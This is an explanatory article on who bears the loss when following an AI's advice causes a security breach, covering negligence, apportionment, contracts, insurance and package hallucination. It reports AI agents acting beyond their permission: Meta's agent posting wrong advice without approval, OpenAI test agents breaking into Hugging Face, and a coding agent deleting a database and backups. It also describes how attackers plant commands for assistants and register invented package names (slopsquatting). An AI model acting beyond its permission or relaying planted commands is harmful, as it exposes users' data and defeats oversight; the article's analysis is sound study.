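# Who should pay when following an AI's suggestion causes a security breach

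## The parties, the breach and the rules that divide a loss

AI assistants often tell people which command to run, which package to install or which number to call for support. Some of this advice is wrong, and criminals have learned to plant some of it. When a person follows such advice and loses money, passwords or data, civil liability law determines who bears the loss, mostly under rules that judges and legislators made before these systems existed.

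Suppose a freelance bookkeeper cannot open a damaged spreadsheet and asks the AI assistant on her laptop for help. The assistant searches the web, finds a repair guide and suggests a one-line command from it. She pastes and runs the command, which installs an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker. By the next morning, someone has emptied her business account and downloaded her clients' tax records.

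The theft is a compromise, meaning a breach of security: malware on a device, stolen credentials, or data exposed to people with no right to it. The command was a recommendation, a term that covers any AI output a person can act on, from a plain answer or a link to a piece of code. (Lawyers use "breach" on its own for a failure to take proper care, and the two senses are easy to confuse.)

A loss of this general kind can happen without malware. Android Authority reported that Alex Rivlin, a business owner who wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise, called a customer-service number that Google's AI answer gave him. The number belonged to scammers. He gave them his card details, and unauthorised charges followed.

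### Who is involved

At least six parties are involved in the bookkeeper's loss. The model provider trained the AI model. The tool integrator built that model into the assistant and decided, for instance, whether it should warn people before suggesting a command from an unfamiliar website. The platform carried the attacker's material. In this case it is the search engine that listed the fake guide, but in others it is a package registry, an add-on marketplace or a host of shared chats. The bookkeeper is the user, and the attacker wrote the guide. Her clients are third parties who did not use the assistant but whose records were stolen.

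One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains models, builds them into its search engine and runs the search engine, so it can be model provider, tool integrator and platform in a single incident. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in fitting AI companies into India's consumer protection statute, which recognises manufacturers, sellers and service providers. A firm that adapts someone else's model might count as a seller, and also as a service provider if it serves customers itself. The paper also cites an incident in which a coding agent (an AI system that can run commands and use other software) deleted a company's entire database and its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude model inside another firm's coding tool, and the company that lost the data had given it access. Anthropic and the coding tool's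 maker are both plausible defendants, and the company that lost the data could plausibly be responsible for its own loss.

The roles matter because each party knows different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, but they work closest to where the harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about failures that developers or adapting firms have already identified. The paper concludes that giving one party every obligation would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. This concern about regulation is somewhat less serious for compensation, because a party that pays the victim can often recover part of the sum from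 others who were liable, a right known as recourse.

### What a negligence claim needs

In its summary of English law, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes negligence as the main route to compensation where no contract settles the matter. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by falling below the required standard, and that this breach caused her foreseeable harm. She must also have suffered actual damage, so she cannot claim for a near miss.

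Duty is probably easiest to establish against the tool integrator, whose product she used. The model provider may never have dealt with her. Courts are also wary of recognising a duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage.

Breach of duty is hard to prove because a bad answer does not by itself show carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce would look for careless acts that permitted the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. The bookkeeper would therefore want evidence that the integrator knew its assistant repeated commands from unvetted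 pages and released it without a check. Most of that evidence is in the integrator's files.

To decide causation, courts start with the "but for" question of whether she would have lost the passwords if the defendant had taken care. If the fake guide was also at the top of the ordinary search results, the integrator can argue that she would have found it and run the command anyway. Several careless defendants can make causation harder to prove by blaming each other. English law has a principle for damage that would not have occurred but for the collective action of several wrongdoers, and Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) finds no reason why courts could not apply it to AI.

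Foreseeability may be the most disputed issue. Legal experts cited in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean account of New York Times reporting, expect it to be a principal test in American suits over AI accidents. A claimant has some basis for alleging fault if a company knew of a risk and did nothing, but fault is much harder to establish when the AI's behaviour surprised the developer too. The bookkeeper is fairly well placed on this element, since nobody in the software business could call a malicious command on a web page unforeseeable.

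Four other bodies of law can change the result:

- Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product answer for the harm it causes, in some systems without proof of carelessness; the defect may lie in the design itself.
- Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false information on which someone reasonably relied.
- Contract lets the parties allocate the risk between themselves in advance, often through standard terms that the user has not read.
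- Safe harbours shield a service from liability for material that other people supplied, sometimes on conditions.

Each of these rules has gaps that matter in a security breach. Slaughter and May think strict liability in England is probably relevant only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. The Indian statute that Kumar and colleagues examined excludes services provided free of charge, and its definition of harm for product liability omits commercial and economic loss. If a person drained her own account by following a free chatbot's advice, her claim could fail on both grounds. On contract, Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* warns that companies may change their user agreements without notice, and that corporate customers can negotiate protections that users of free tools do not get.

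Her clients, unlike her, signed no AI company's terms and made no mistake. They can sue the bookkeeper for failing to protect their records, and Burges Salmon reports the Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. They would probably sue others too. Matt Henshon, who chairs an American Bar Association committee on AI, told Communications of the ACM that a person harmed by a flawed product made with AI would likely sue the individual who used the tool, that person's employer and the AI company together. So one pasted command may make the bookkeeper a claimant for the money in her account and a defendant for the tax records.

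### The attacker, and the companies left behind

The attacker is the most blameworthy party and is liable on almost any theory, but collecting damages from them is difficult. People who spread infostealers typically work under false names, often from countries where a foreign judgment is hard to enforce, and they move the proceeds quickly. Even an arrest may lead to a prison sentence but no compensation for the victim. In practice, the dispute is then between the victim and the companies, which can be found and sued and in many cases have insurance.

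The companies will naturally reply that a criminal caused the breach. Lawyers call the attacker's conduct an intervening act, and a deliberate crime by a third person often, but not always, breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the loss. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the English Court of Appeal held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen after he went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, because theft was the very thing that locking the door would have guarded against. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because they had not known that intruders were lighting fires there. American courts reach broadly similar results by asking whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the earlier conduct careless.

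Slaughter and May report that the Taskforce doubts that developers and deployers would be liable for what criminals do with their AI systems, except where the AI was plainly dangerous or the company ought to have stopped the misuse. That approach fits a criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware better than it fits the bookkeeper's case. Her attacker may never have used the assistant. He left text where the assistant would read it, and the assistant passed it on to her as help. The decorator's case seems a closer comparison, at least for a tool integrator that knew about planted commands and did not guard against them. The argument is weaker against a model provider whose model only repeated text it received from another company's tool.

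### Dividing $100,000

When more than one party is at fault, the outcome depends heavily on apportionment rules, which differ between countries and between American states. Suppose the bookkeeper's own loss is $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the tool integrator, 30% to the platform and 20% to her, for running a command she did not understand. In this example, the model provider was not careless.

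Under comparative fault, the court reduces her compensation by her share of the blame, so her award is $80,000. Most American states also deny any award once the claimant's share reaches about half. If her share were 60%, she would receive nothing in those states and $40,000 in a state without the cut-off. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault on her part, even 1%, defeats the claim. A few American jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, still use this rule. English law also uses the term "contributory negligence", but since a 1945 statute it has meant a reduction in the award, so it works much like comparative fault.

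The type of liability determines whom she can collect the $80,000 from. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the integrator owes $50,000 and the platform owes $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the full $80,000 from either one. If the integrator pays it all, it can seek $30,000 from the platform. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 provides this right of recourse.

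These two rules produce the same result if both companies can pay. The results differ if the platform is a small add-on marketplace that has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, the bookkeeper collects $50,000 and absorbs the missing $30,000 on top of her own $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the integrator pays $80,000 and can't recover the platform's $30,000 share. Some American states instead spread the unpaid share over the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The integrator then pays about $71,400.

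The percentages so far leave out the attacker. States disagree on whether a jury may assign a share to an absent criminal, and this choice can affect the calculation more than any other. If the attacker is assigned 60%, the other shares shrink in proportion, to 20% for the integrator, 12% for the platform and 8% for the bookkeeper.

| Rule | She collects if both companies can pay | She collects if the platform has no money |
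|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence as a complete bar | $0 | $0 |
| Several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Several liability, with the unpaid share spread over the others | $80,000 | about $71,400 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Several liability, attacker given 60% | $32,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability, attacker given 60% | $92,000 | $92,000 |

The last two rows show why victims object to several liability and defendants object to joint and several liability. Under several liability, naming a thief whom nobody can find cuts the victim's recovery from $80,000 to $32,000, even though the companies were just as careless. Under joint and several liability with a bankrupt platform, an integrator with a fifth of the fault pays 92% of the loss. Many states have compromised, for example by reserving joint liability for defendants above a certain share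 of fault. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as stolen money and applies several liability to non-economic losses such as distress.

The 20% is also a rough assumption. A court would probably expect more caution from a company with its own security staff than from a bookkeeper who asked an AI assistant because she could not judge the command herself.

### Attacks that nobody recommended

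An AI agent can also cause a breach without anyone following advice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and a nonprofit's suit, which Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes.

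In cases like that, no user relied on a recommendation, so there is no user's share of the fault to subtract. The central issue is whether the company kept control of its own system. In *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the company to a tiger's owner who put no lock on the cage. The Taskforce is also much more willing to find liability here than for misuse by criminals. Pinsent Masons quote its view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

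When an AI makes a recommendation, a person must act on it before it can cause harm. Reed and colleagues note that this person makes the final decision only "in theory at least", since people who work with AI suggestions may start approving whatever appears. An agent that installs a malicious package while doing a job for its user is a borderline case, but it belongs with the recommendation cases because the user set the task and chose to let the agent act, and the first loss occurs on the user's own machine.

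### What courts have decided

As of 6 December 2026, no court appears to have decided a claim for a security breach that someone suffered by following an AI's recommendation. Searches of news and legal commentary that day found no such judgment, but they did not cover court dockets, which could contain an unreported ruling. The absence is not very surprising. In July, when the Taskforce published its statement, 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) described AI liability in general as an area where "few cases have yet reached the courts".

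The nearest rulings concern false statements without any security failure. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misrepresentations to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. That ruling helps a claimant suing a business over its own chatbot's statements more than it helps the bookkeeper, whose assistant was a general-purpose tool repeating a stranger's web page.

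In other fields, people have begun to sue over harm from following a chatbot's advice. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) covers a Californian who claims to have relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) discusses a claimant that settled a lawsuit, then sued OpenAI for interfering after its opponent asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. That claimant had never asked ChatGPT anything itself, and the bookkeeper's clients would be in a similar position if they sued the maker of her assistant.

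The closest litigation on the security side may be over Tea, a dating-advice app that leaked sensitive personal information in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) reports negligence claims against the company amid allegations that it had relied on AI-written code. The plaintiffs are people whose data leaked, and they are suing the business that allegedly used the AI.

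## Meta's data exposure after an engineer followed an AI agent's advice

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum. Another employee, a software engineer, used an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information, which first reported the events, based on internal messages and an incident report, compared the agent to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts.

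The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The advice was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see systems and sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Engadget reports that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach.

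The data seems to have stayed inside Meta, but it was still compromised because people without authorisation could open it. The case is simpler than most because one company had nearly every role. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists Meta as the agent's developer and deployer, and lists both Meta and its users as harmed parties.

### Could a human have made the same mistake?

Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled" and that a human could also have given wrong advice. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question. A footer disclosed that it was a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. The spokesperson added that the breach would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other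 checks".

The comparison with a human has some legal force, because it is hard to call the agent's builder careless over a mistake that a competent engineer could easily have made. If a separate company had sold Meta the agent, it would probably rely heavily on this argument.

The comparison with a human colleague helps Meta much less. If a human colleague had posted careless advice and another employee had acted on it, Meta would normally be liable to outsiders for what both of them did. So even if the comparison is fair, Meta is about as liable as it would have been without any AI.

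The comparison also leaves out how the advice reached the forum. A human colleague chooses to publish an answer under their own name, but this engineer never approved the agent's post. A claimant's lawyer would want to know why Meta let the agent post without approval, which concerns Meta's design choices rather than the quality of one answer.

The remark about "other checks" is also awkward for Meta. A company that size has to expect employees to make mistakes, and it decides whether changes affecting access to user data need a second person's review. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." If one employee's misplaced trust was enough to expose user data, a court could reasonably look for fault in Meta's controls.

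### Why the employer answers to outsiders

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took all reasonable care. English lawyers call this vicarious liability, and American lawyers often call it *respondeat superior*. The employer profits from the work and can insure against its risks, and usually only the employer has enough money to pay.

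The main limit on vicarious liability is that the employee's wrong must be closely connected with the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor had put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not his employer's business. The Meta employee was trying to solve a problem at work, using advice from a tool Meta had supplied, so Meta could hardly use the same defence.

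In theory, a careless employee is personally liable too, and in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957) the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover its loss from an employee whose carelessness caused it. Employers rarely try this. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, section 2802 of the Labor Code would also be an obstacle, because it requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

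Vicarious liability depends on a human wrongdoer. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a claimant can't hold Meta vicariously liable for the agent's errors. The claim would have to be based on the conduct of the employees who used the agent, or on Meta's decisions about how to build and deploy it.

### What data protection law asks of the company that holds the data

Data protection law reaches a similar result more directly, because it places the duty on the company that decides how and why to use the data (the "controller" in European law). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller must take security measures appropriate to the risk. It counts unauthorised access as a personal data breach, with no exception for a company's own staff. The controller must also notify its regulator of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach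 is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

In *GP v juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by pointing to the failure of a person acting under its authority. A German company had kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected to it, and it argued that someone on its staff had failed to follow instructions. The same rule should probably apply when a company blames an employee who trusted the company's own AI agent.

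Meta's statement that no data was mishandled matters more for compensation, since claimants have to show damage. In a 2024 case, a shop run by the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn had given one customer's paperwork to another and got it back within about half an hour. The Court of Justice held that fear of misuse is not compensable damage if the recipient demonstrably never read the data. American claimants face a similar obstacle in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that more than 6,000 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or criminals could not sue for damages there, because the company had not sent those files to anyone. If Meta's logs show that nobody opened the exposed records, most private claims would probably fail.

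A regulator does not need to prove that anyone misused the exposed data. In September 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable form on internal systems, although Meta had found no evidence of abuse. The fine is a useful precedent for the March incident, but it concerned a long-standing practice rather than a two-hour lapse.

### If the model, the agent and the employer had been separate

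The agent was Meta's own, so Meta could not make a supplier pay. Most businesses, however, buy their AI tools. Suppose an employer licenses an agent from a tool integrator, which runs it on a model provider's model. The same kind of advice leads to a leak of customer records, and the employer pays $2 million to settle with its customers. How much of that it can recover depends mostly on standard contracts.

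Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require businesses that build products on its Claude models to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, including whether a human should review them. These businesses must also tell their own users that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". If the employer sued for negligent misrepresentation, the suppliers would use warnings like these to argue that the employer's reliance on the outputs was unreasonable.

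One example of a tool integrator is Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build. Its *Terms of Service*, which governed individual subscriptions before the renaming, put all the risks of using Cursor's suggestions on the user. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that the company added this warning in June 2025.

| | Anthropic, commercial | OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Anysphere, individual |
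|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that output is accurate | None | None, though the service must match its documentation | None |
| Who must check the output | Customer | Customer | User |
| Cap on the company's liability | Fees for the past 12 months | Payments for the past 12 months | Payments for the past 6 months, or $100 if that is more |
| Claims the company will cover for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
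| Claims the customer must cover for the company | Those over its inputs or data, or banned uses | Those over its applications or content, or use in breach of the agreement | Those over misuse, breach of the terms or of the law, or infringing inputs |

The last two rows concern indemnities, which are promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to pay if someone sues a customer because an output infringed a copyright, for example. Neither makes that promise for a leak that resulted from bad security advice, even though a security failure could easily cost a customer more than a copyright claim.

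OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap has an exception only for indemnities, and it expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. But California law governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. The cap still applies to ordinary carelessness, the most likely allegation after bad advice. A newer OpenAI agreement, which took effect on 1 January 2026, still limits recovery to twelve months' payments, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

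Now suppose the employer paid $60,000 for the agent over the past year, under a contract with a twelve-month cap. A court puts 40% of the fault on the employer, 40% on the integrator and 20% on the model provider. If fault alone determined who paid, the employer would recover $800,000 from the integrator and $400,000 from the model provider, and bear the remaining $800,000 itself.

The cap reduces the first of those sums to $60,000. In England, an express contract term that regulates or excludes contribution overrides the contribution statute, and American courts generally enforce caps agreed between businesses. The employer might not get even the $60,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect and consequential losses, and an integrator with a similar clause would argue that the employer's settlement with its customers is such a loss.

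The employer has no contract with the model provider, so no liability cap applies between them. The employer would have to show that the model provider was itself liable to the customers, which is hard when the loss is purely economic. If the employer succeeded, it would recover $400,000. But a model provider using OpenAI's terms could then claim that money from the integrator, because the integrator has agreed to cover claims over its own applications, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. The employer would bear $1.54 million of the loss, the integrator $460,000 and the model provider nothing.

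Many American courts require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness. If a court refused to enforce the indemnity, the model provider would pay its own $400,000 share and the integrator would pay only $60,000. The employer would pay $1.54 million either way.

Contracts for agents go further in placing responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, cover its Dots agents and other features that act on a user's behalf. The terms make users responsible for these features' actions, including "actions they take and content they share on your behalf", and require users to provide appropriate oversight for the task. That wording would cover an unapproved forum post like the one at Meta, although a user could object that an agent that posts without permission isn't acting on anyone's behalf. Under Anysphere's terms, a user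 who lets the tool run code without review accepts all the risks, expressly including data loss and security vulnerabilities.

Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers, promises commercially reasonable efforts, in line with industry standards, to keep malware from reaching customers through the service. That promise could help a business whose coding assistant passed on an infostealer, if Anysphere had skipped checks that its competitors perform. It would not have helped with the Meta incident, where the advice was wrong but not malicious. The contract also extends its warranty disclaimers to the outside suppliers of the AI models, so the business customer can't easily claim a warranty from them either.

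Consumers are better protected than businesses against terms like these. For example, the EU's new product liability directive bars companies from using contract terms to avoid liability to injured individuals, but a business that has lost money cannot claim under it.

### Insurance

An employer that has to bear most of a $2 million loss will turn to its insurers. Commercial general liability, the usual policy for accidents, often excludes data breaches. A software firm may need both cyber insurance, which typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying the people affected and defending claims, and professional liability insurance (often called errors and omissions cover), which is for mistakes in the company's services.

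Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for directors' liability and professional liability policies. It removes cover for claims arising out of any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

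Courts in many American states read the words "arising out of" broadly, requiring only a modest causal link. At Meta, an employee made the harmful change, but did so because of an AI agent's answer, so an insurer with Berkley's wording would have a good argument for refusing to pay. The argument could still fail, because insurers usually have to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to read unclear exclusions against them.

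Verisk's wording matters less here than the cyber policy, because a general liability policy would often not have covered a data breach anyway. A business that uses AI tools would want written confirmation that its cyber cover applies when an employee follows AI advice, since that is neither a conventional hack nor a simple equipment failure. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI rather than excluding it. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

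### Borrowing the cloud industry's model

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard from a company that finds security flaws in AI tools, proposes a clearer division of duties. The company reported its findings to AI vendors and says nearly all replied that the problems were out of scope for their security programmes. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but not for planted instructions, browser weaknesses or user error.

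The proposal copies an arrangement from cloud computing. Providers such as Amazon secure the data centres and the underlying software, and customers secure what they put there, including their data, settings and user accounts. For AI, the division would depend on the product. The vendor of a standalone chatbot would be responsible for the platform and the safety of its interface, and the customer for how people use it and what data they enter. For AI browsers, coding assistants and products with plug-ins, the vendor would have to restrict what outside tools can do, and customers would vet the tools they install. An organisation that builds its own agent on someone else's model would be responsible for the system's design, data flows and daily security, and the model provider for the model and its safeguards.

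Under this scheme, Meta would keep most of the responsibility for the March incident, because the failures concerned how its agent could post and how its staff could change access. Responsibility for the advice itself is much less clear. A cloud customer can usually tell whether a fault was in the provider's machine or in its own settings, but an AI's wrong answer may come from the model, the integrator's instructions, a document the agent read or the user's vague question, and often comes from several of these together. Classifying such an error as a failure of "model integrity" or of customer use seems to restate the dispute over who is responsible.

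A list of security duties also doesn't settle who pays. In 2019, an intruder got through a badly configured firewall that the bank Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud and took data on about 100 million Americans. The bank paid an $80 million regulatory penalty and agreed to a $190 million settlement with customers. The cloud industry's shared-responsibility model already divided duties clearly enough to identify the bank's error. For AI, such a list would probably be most useful as evidence, because a court could treat an accepted industry standard as a guide to what each company should have done. It would help victims and smaller customers more if liability caps were higher for the duties that vendors accepted.

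### The small business with a leaking app

Contract terms are hardest on a small business that sells an app made largely from AI suggestions. Like Meta, it is responsible to its customers, but it has no security department and cannot negotiate with its suppliers.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a documented example of such a leak. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he had written none of its code. He used vibe coding, in which a person describes what the software should do and an AI writes it. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, because nobody had set the rules that limit what each visitor can see. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens for agents. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning. Engadget attributes the flaw to an oversight in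 the vibe-coded platform. Meta has since bought Moltbook.

If users of an app like this sued, the origin of the code would be a poor defence. Matthew Wilson, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) that he would ask whether the business had been trusted with private information and whether it got out. He said that how it got out "doesn't really matter that much to the law". That is somewhat too strong for a negligence claim, which the business can still defeat by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who is not a lawyer, similarly told IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* that he expected the business to be liable because it collected the data and agreed to protect it.

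An owner who can't read the code will find it difficult to show that they took reasonable precautions. Bloomberg Law describes tests by the security firm Tenzai in which every coding agent introduced significant vulnerabilities. Results like that make it hard for the owner to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The lawyers in the article recommend keeping records of the prompts, the outputs and the security process, so that a business can prove what it checked. For a small firm, paying an outside specialist to test the app before launch would probably be better evidence of care than a long policy document. When the article appeared in May 2026, no federal court had dealt with a breach that exploited vibe-coded software.

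The owner could argue, perhaps correctly, that the coding tool was at fault for leaving the database open. Suppose the app leaks the records of 5,000 customers, who settle for $100 each, and the owner pays $20 a month for the tool. Under Anysphere's terms for individual subscribers, the owner could recover at most $120 of the $500,000 loss. IT Brew quotes Sanders advising companies to negotiate over vendors' requests for indemnity. This is sensible for a large buyer, but a person on a $20 plan has to accept the standard terms or use another tool.

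The app's customers never agreed to the coding tool's terms, so the $120 cap does not bind them. They could sue Anysphere directly, but they would have to persuade a court that it owed a duty to people who used its subscribers' software. Subscribers also promise to cover Anysphere's losses from their own breaches of the law, so if the leak broke a data protection statute, Anysphere could try to recover from the app's owner whatever it had paid the customers.

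## Code suggestions that name software packages that do not exist

A coding tool can also cause a security breach by getting a single package name wrong. Programmers build most software from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in online registries. The main registries are PyPI for the Python programming language and npm for JavaScript. A command such as `pip install`, followed by a name, downloads whatever package has that name, and the package can then run code on the developer's computer.

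AI models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. A model predicts likely text without checking the package registry, unless the tool around it adds that check. Package names follow loose conventions, so a model can combine real parts into a plausible name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, a real package, and `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist. Many real packages also have one name in the registry and another in code. Python programmers install `opencv-python`, for example, but import it as `cv2`. A model trained on tutorials may put the wrong name in an install command.

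Attackers can exploit this without contacting the victim or the AI company, in a technique known as slopsquatting. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes the packages it invents, and publishes malware under those names. Later the model suggests one of the names to a developer, whose install command now runs the malware instead of failing with an error. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160 in model fees.

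### How often models invent packages

Churilov, an independent researcher, published a corrected version of his study in November 2026. In April he had given five models the same set of almost 40,000 programming questions, about half from Stack Overflow and half written by AI, and collected 199,840 answers. In November he looked up the suspicious package names in the live registries and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

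| Model | Invented share of all packages mentioned | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

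GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. According to Churilov, the commercial models in that study invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they suggested, and the open-source models 21.7%. The worst models have improved a lot, but the best 2026 result is no better than the best 2024 result, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. AI companies have released stronger models since April, and Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up.

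All five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by a single edit, so a person checking by eye could easily miss the difference.

Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep criminals from using the name. He had mistakenly left his list of shared names online for those six months. The names on it had no more registrations than the rest, though the study could only have detected a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

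As a rough estimate, if a model invents 4% of the packages it mentions, and people later register 1% of the invented names regardless of how often the model suggests them, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a registered package. Many of those packages may be harmless. The risk to one developer is small, but a popular assistant makes an enormous number of suggestions.

The risk may be lower still in routine work. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found no invented packages in 1,134 Python programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks. Those tasks used well-known libraries, and the models made mistakes only when prompts asked for obscure or made-up libraries by name. The wider range of questions in Churilov's study probably explains much of the difference. A defendant would cite the zero result to argue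 that the danger is remote, but the claimant could fairly answer that people turn to an assistant most when they don't know the libraries.

### Is an install command a product?

Suppose a freelance web developer in California asks a coding assistant how to read an unusual file format. The assistant suggests a command to install a package whose name it made up, and an attacker registered that name last month. The developer runs the command, and malware steals his cryptocurrency and the passwords to his clients' systems.

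It would be difficult to prove that the tool integrator was careless, so the injured party might turn to product liability. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* says this law matters most where ordinary tort rules would leave an injured person without compensation. But product liability developed around physical goods, and a package name is information. No American court appears to have ruled on an invented package name, so both sides would have to argue from other kinds of cases.

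The defendant's best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. The court reasoned that strict liability might deter people from sharing knowledge, and that society accepts the risk of ideas spreading in ways no one can control. The readers proposed an exception for books that teach dangerous physical activities, but the court thought it could not clearly distinguish those from other books of advice.

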